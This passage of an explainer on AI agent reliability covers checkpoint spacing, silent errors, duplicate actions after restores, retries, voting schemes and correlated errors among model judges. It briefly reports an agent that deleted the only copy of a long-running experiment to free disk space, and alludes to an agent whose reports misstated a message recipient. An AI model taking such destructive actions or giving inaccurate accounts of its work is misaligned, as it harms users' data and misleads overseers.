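This assumes that a repeated block is no harder than any other. If a block that failed once fails again half the time, the chance that a rerun ends in a correct block drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90.9%. A block is then correct with probability 0.9044 + 0.0956 × 0.9 × 0.909 = 98.3%, and the whole task succeeds 84% of the time. The success rate falls because more attempts are faulty and the check misses a tenth of them.

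The detection rate matters more than anything else in this example:

| Faulty blocks caught | Success if reruns are fresh chances | Success if half the reruns fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 73% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

Success also depends on how many reruns the agent is allowed. If it may repeat each block only once, success is 84% when reruns are independent attempts and 58% when half of them fail. In the second case, the check flags about three-quarters of the blocks that end up faulty, so the agent can stop and hand the task to a person. False alarms have less effect on success. A check that also rejects 10% of correct blocks at random lowers success only from 90% to 89%, but it raises the extra work from 9% to 21%.

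The number of steps between checks has little effect on success but a large effect on the total work. The last column below assumes that each check, including the save that follows it, takes as much work as two steps.

| Steps between checks | Success | Steps carried out | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 101 | 303 |
| 5 | 90.2% | 105 | 146 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 109 | 131 |
| 20 | 89.6% | 120 | 132 |
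| 50 | 88.1% | 155 | 161 |
| 100 | 85.2% | 233 | 238 |

In the example, the agent makes about one error per hundred steps, and the check misses a tenth of the faults wherever it is placed. Real checks probably get worse as blocks get longer. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agents' runs. The best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of command-line runs, and accuracy fell further as runs lengthened. These figures are not detection rates for the example, because finding the exact step in a whole run is harder than noticing an error somewhere in ten steps. But if the check caught only 30% of faulty blocks, the task would succeed 49% of the time.

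### How often to save

Supercomputer operators have had to decide how often to save checkpoints since the 1970s. A program that runs for days on thousands of processors will sometimes crash, and without a saved state it has to start again. Saving more often reduces the work that must be repeated after a crash, but each save also takes time.

Let *C* be the time one save takes, μ the mean time between failures and *W* the amount of work between saves. Saving costs *C*/*W* per unit of work. A crash comes halfway through a period on average, so repeated work costs *W*/(2μ). The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula:

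$$W = \sqrt{2\mu C}$$

If a save takes six minutes and the machine fails every five hours, the program should save once an hour. In the example above, with one error per hundred steps and saves that take two steps each, the formula gives an interval of 20 steps. Because the formula takes a square root, misjudging the error rate by a factor of four throws the interval off by a factor of only two.

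*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, lists the assumptions behind this derivation: failures arrive at a constant rate, the system detects each one immediately, and saving and recovering are quick compared with the time between failures. Daly's version also allows for recovery time, by adding it to μ. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) note in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that the two versions give the same answer when recovery is quick. The formula minimises time, not the chance of a wrong result, since a program that detects every crash will eventually finish correctly however badly its operator spaces the saves.

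### Silent errors

Most agent errors don't stop the run. Computer scientists call an error silent when the program continues with corrupted data. Silent errors make the formula invalid in two ways.

The first is simple arithmetic. A crash wastes half a period on average, but a silent error goes unnoticed until the check at the end, so the whole period is lost. If *V* is the cost of the check, the total waste becomes (*V* + *C*)/*W* + *W*/μ, and the best interval is

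$$W = \sqrt{\mu(V+C)}$$

If a check and save together take as much work as two steps, this gives 14 steps instead of 20. The difference matters little, because the total work in the table is almost the same at 10 steps and at 20.

The second problem is more serious, because a save may preserve the error. A 100-step run with the median timings from Wang and colleagues' failed runs would make its error at step 18 and show a symptom at step 85. If the agent saves every ten steps, the seven saves from step 20 to step 80 all contain the error. An agent that kept only its last three saves would have no error-free save to return to.

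Aupy and colleagues proved that a delay in detecting errors doesn't change the best interval between saves, because the delay wastes the same amount of time for each error however the saves are spaced. But their proof assumes that the operator keeps every save and knows which is the last sound one. They recommend checking the work just before saving it, so that the latest checked save is always safe.

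Saving an agent's conversation and files is usually quick, while a useful check may take longer because it needs another model or a person. Aupy and colleagues suggest making several saves for each check in that case. If the check fails, the software works back through the saves until it finds a correct one. Sometimes saving takes longer than checking, as when the save copies a whole virtual machine and the check only runs a few tests. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that adding two further checks between saves is worthwhile whenever a check takes less than a third as long as a save. Checks that miss some errors are still useful, but they work best when spaced unevenly.

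### When the risk changes during the run

A constant failure rate is also doubtful, since METR's results suggest that the rate falls during a task, as it does in supercomputers. If so, checkpoints should be spaced further apart as the task goes on, but Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that the optimal schedule is known only for a constant rate.

For agents, the hazard may fall only because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones. If so, lengthening the intervals between checkpoints on a fixed schedule would be a mistake on the hard tasks. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe an adaptive rule that would suit both cases. It starts with a guess at the failure rate, shortens the interval after a failure, and lengthens it only after several periods without one.

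### Actions that cannot be undone

The formulas treat every loss as work that can be repeated. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent was building a project when the disk filled up. The agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A check ten steps later might have detected the deletion, but restoring a saved conversation would not have recovered the data.

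A check therefore belongs immediately before any irreversible action, even if the formula would place the next check elsewhere. The check's value depends on how much damage a wrong action would do. If 1% of deletions are wrong and a $1 check catches 90% of those, the check pays for itself once a wrong deletion costs more than $1/(0.01 × 0.9), or about $111.

Restoring a saved state can cause damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to transfer $500. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. Then a malformed reply from another service crashes the agent, and the software restores the state from before the payment. In that state the transfer is still to be done, so the agent makes it again, and the payee receives $1,000 in total.

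Ordinary programs avoid duplicate payments by sending the same reference number on every retry, so the bank recognises the repeat. An agent restored from a checkpoint writes its request again and makes up a new number. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably keep the request the same, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. They also found complaints of repeated or stale tool actions in the forums and documentation of 12 agent frameworks, including e-mails sent twice and cards charged twice.

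In the 100-step example, the check triggers a rerun of any given block 8.6% of the time. If the agent makes a payment during that block, it will repeat the block after paying in 86 of every 1,000 runs.

It is safest to have ordinary code create the reference number and store it outside the state that a restore rewinds. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general tool that keeps a log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the tool returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the request. The researchers have not built the tool yet, and the model could misjudge a request.

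Checks, retries and checkpoints don't repair a bad plan. This is the main reason restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Planning, self-correction and second attempts

Vasileva tested each of three remedies on three models, using prompts with many constraints. The tests again measured each model's threshold, the point at which most responses miss at least one constraint.

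Having models write a plan before the text barely slowed the decline in pass rates, compared with a control group that had the same token allowance but no planning instructions. With each added constraint, the average pass rate fell to 95.2% of its previous level with a plan and 94.8% without one. GPT-5.5's threshold dropped from eight constraints to seven with planning.

In the self-correction trial, each model was asked to check and revise its own answer. GPT-5.5's threshold rose from seven constraints to eight, and its all-pass rate rose by 3.7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-pass rate rose by 11.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.7's did not change. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three, gained the most, probably because it had more near misses to repair. The comparison is approximate because some second passes failed to run.

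For the retry trial, each model answered every prompt five times, and the prompt counted as a success if any answer met all the constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's threshold rose from three to five. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of five succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

Under this formula, the gain peaks at 53.5 points, when a single attempt succeeds 33% of the time. The table compares the largest measured gains with the forecast that assumes independent attempts.

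| Model | Measured gain | Gain if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

The models achieved about two-fifths of the forecast. They worded nearly all of the five answers differently but made the same mistake.

A simple mixture of prompts would give the same result. Suppose that a model always fails on 44% of prompts and has a 59% chance of success on each attempt at the rest. One attempt then succeeds on 33% of all prompts and five attempts on 55%, a gain of 22 points. Further attempts would add at most one more point. In that case an operator should stop after a few failures and change something, such as the model or the prompt.

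The trial also had an advantage that most deployed agents lack. A program could tell which of the five answers was correct. Without one, something has to choose. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes, and used it to pick the best of several runs by the same agent. The success rates were as follows:

| Kind of task | One run | Best run according to Scout |
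|---|---|---|
| Command line | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| Software repair | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Biology data | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout removed almost half of the failures in command-line tasks, but only about a tenth of those in software repair and 6% in biology. The small gain in biology is still encouraging because Scout's training data included no biology runs. Choosing among complete runs also requires an agent that can try several times without consequences, which is possible in a benchmark but not with a real customer's account.

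### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most striking success for retries. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution in one go start to fail at around six disks, or 63 moves.

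MAKER gives each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next call. The only earlier mistake that can reach a call is a wrong position that the vote has accepted.

At every move, the system collects answers until one of them is ahead of all others by *k* votes. Suppose a single answer is correct with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is

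$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

and the chance of *s* correct moves in a row is this figure to the power *s*. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes would give a perfect solution only 35% of the time. A lead of three would give one 99.9% of the time.

Before counting votes, the system also discards answers as suspect if they exceed 750 tokens or have the wrong format. The model's error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed 700 tokens. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, a kind of failure that voting cannot correct.

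If one answer costs *c* and survives this filter with probability *v*, the expected cost of the whole task is about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2p-1)}$$

The necessary lead *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, with no discarded answers, the formulas give these figures:

| Error rate per answer | Lead needed | Expected number of answers |
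|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 votes | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 votes | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 votes | 10.5 million |

A cheap model that makes more errors can cost less overall than an expensive one that rarely errs, which is why Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model.

The same analysis supports using very short blocks. If each call handles *m* moves, the computation needed rises by a factor of about (1/*p*) to the power *m* − 1, where *p* is the accuracy per move, because two answers agree only if all their moves match. With 99% accuracy per move and the same required lead, blocks of ten moves need 9% more computation than single moves, blocks of a hundred need 2.7 times as much, and blocks of a thousand need about 23,000 times as much. An agent with a separate check can use longer blocks, since it doesn't rely on agreement to recognise a correct one.

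MAKER accepted each move once it led by three votes, and it made every move correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting, which suggests a weakness in the method.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. A few numbers held all the information required for the next call, and software could compare two answers exactly. The moves were about equally hard, and the error rate per move stayed level as disks were added. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure that rate in advance on a random sample, because they knew every correct answer. In their trial, two runs over 10,000 sampled moves had no errors on the same move. A coding agent that has to find the cause of a bug has few of these advantages. Meyerson and colleagues say the method still has to be extended to such open-ended work, though they report promising first results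 on multiplying long numbers.

### Where the model is usually wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. With 15 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 255 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt explained the strategy and the model made one move per call.

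GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. Length cannot explain the failures at 15, because the puzzles with 16 are longer. Most moves had an error rate close to zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and one wrong answer gets 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

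An average error rate can hide a move that always fails. If the other 254 moves are perfect, the average error rate is 0.4%, and the vote formula would predict almost certain success with a lead of three votes.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy lets the model look ahead. The system first asks for the next move several times and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and again from the one before it. A wrong move often leads, a few moves later, to a position that contradicts the strategy, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. The system then counts how many of these longer answers contain each candidate for the current move, and stops when one leads by three.

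With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 pieces a side and 80% of those with 17. The older o4-mini solved 56% of the 12-piece puzzles, up from 16%. But Qwen3-235B did worse with lookahead, solving 84% of the 14-piece puzzles compared with all of them with plain voting. The method also accepts a wrong answer when the vote is unanimous. If the model gave the same wrong answer for a move 90% of the time, all 13 votes would agree on it about a quarter of the time.

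Splitting work into isolated steps protects each step from earlier errors and the self-conditioning they can cause, but it also removes context that might have helped the model detect a mistake. The best amount of work to do before restarting probably lies between one move and the whole task, and it depends on the model. GPT-5.2 did better on some of the harder puzzles when it could make any number of moves before restarting.

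### Votes and checks that fail together

Different models had trouble with different moves in Checkers Jumping, so a mixed group of models might outvote the errors of any one member. Pushkin and Abbé suggested this but didn't test it. Experiments on judging tasks give less reason to expect it to work.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to trick questions. They assume that each vote depends on an underlying score, part of which is shared between models, and estimate how strongly the scores correlate. When one model voted several times, the median correlation was 1.00, so a majority of three votes was hardly better than one. The correlation between open-weight models from different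 families averaged about 0.6.

At that level, extra voters soon stop helping. If each is right with probability *p* and the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority falls towards a limit and never below it:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is a 14% error rate. Three independent voters of the same accuracy would have a lower error rate, 10%.

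THERP's warning about redundant actions applies here. In Li and Hai's model, when one of these voters is wrong, a second is wrong about half the time, which is between THERP's figures for moderate dependence (31%) and high dependence (60%). Dependence has the greatest effect where a designer relies most on redundancy. Suppose five judges must all approve a piece of work, and each wrongly approves 20% of faulty work. If their errors were independent, all five would approve a faulty piece 0.03% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, they would do so about 3.6% of the time, over a hundred times as often.

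Other tests agree that panels add little:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The panel included weaker models, so part of its deficit is unsurprising.
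- The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for its best single judge.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared pairs of systems using votes from several judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, counting every vote as independent evidence produced a significant difference that disappeared once the test allowed for shared errors.

It is less clear whether models from different companies fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one, and Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after controlling for ability and task type. Using a model from a second provider is still better than asking the same model twice,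 but a designer should measure how many errors the two models share before relying on them to fail independently.

Li and Hai found that choosing the right number of required approvals helped more than modelling shared errors. They set the number according to the relative harm of accepting bad work and rejecting good work, which reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for shared errors reduced it by another 3%.

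In the 100-step example, a second check that also catches 90% of faulty blocks would raise both overall detection and success to 99%, if its misses were independent of the first check's. Under THERP's "high dependence" level, the second check misses 55% of the faulty blocks that the first one missed, so detection rises only to 94.5% and success to 94%.

Giving a checker different evidence may help more than using a different model as the checker. Two models that read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, even if different companies built them. The tests that Rahman and colleagues credit for coding agents' recoveries check the program itself rather than the agent's account of it. In the run with the renamed account, a second model that read only the agent's reports would have read that Alex had been asked, while a program that looked up the message's recipient would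 have found Mike Chen.
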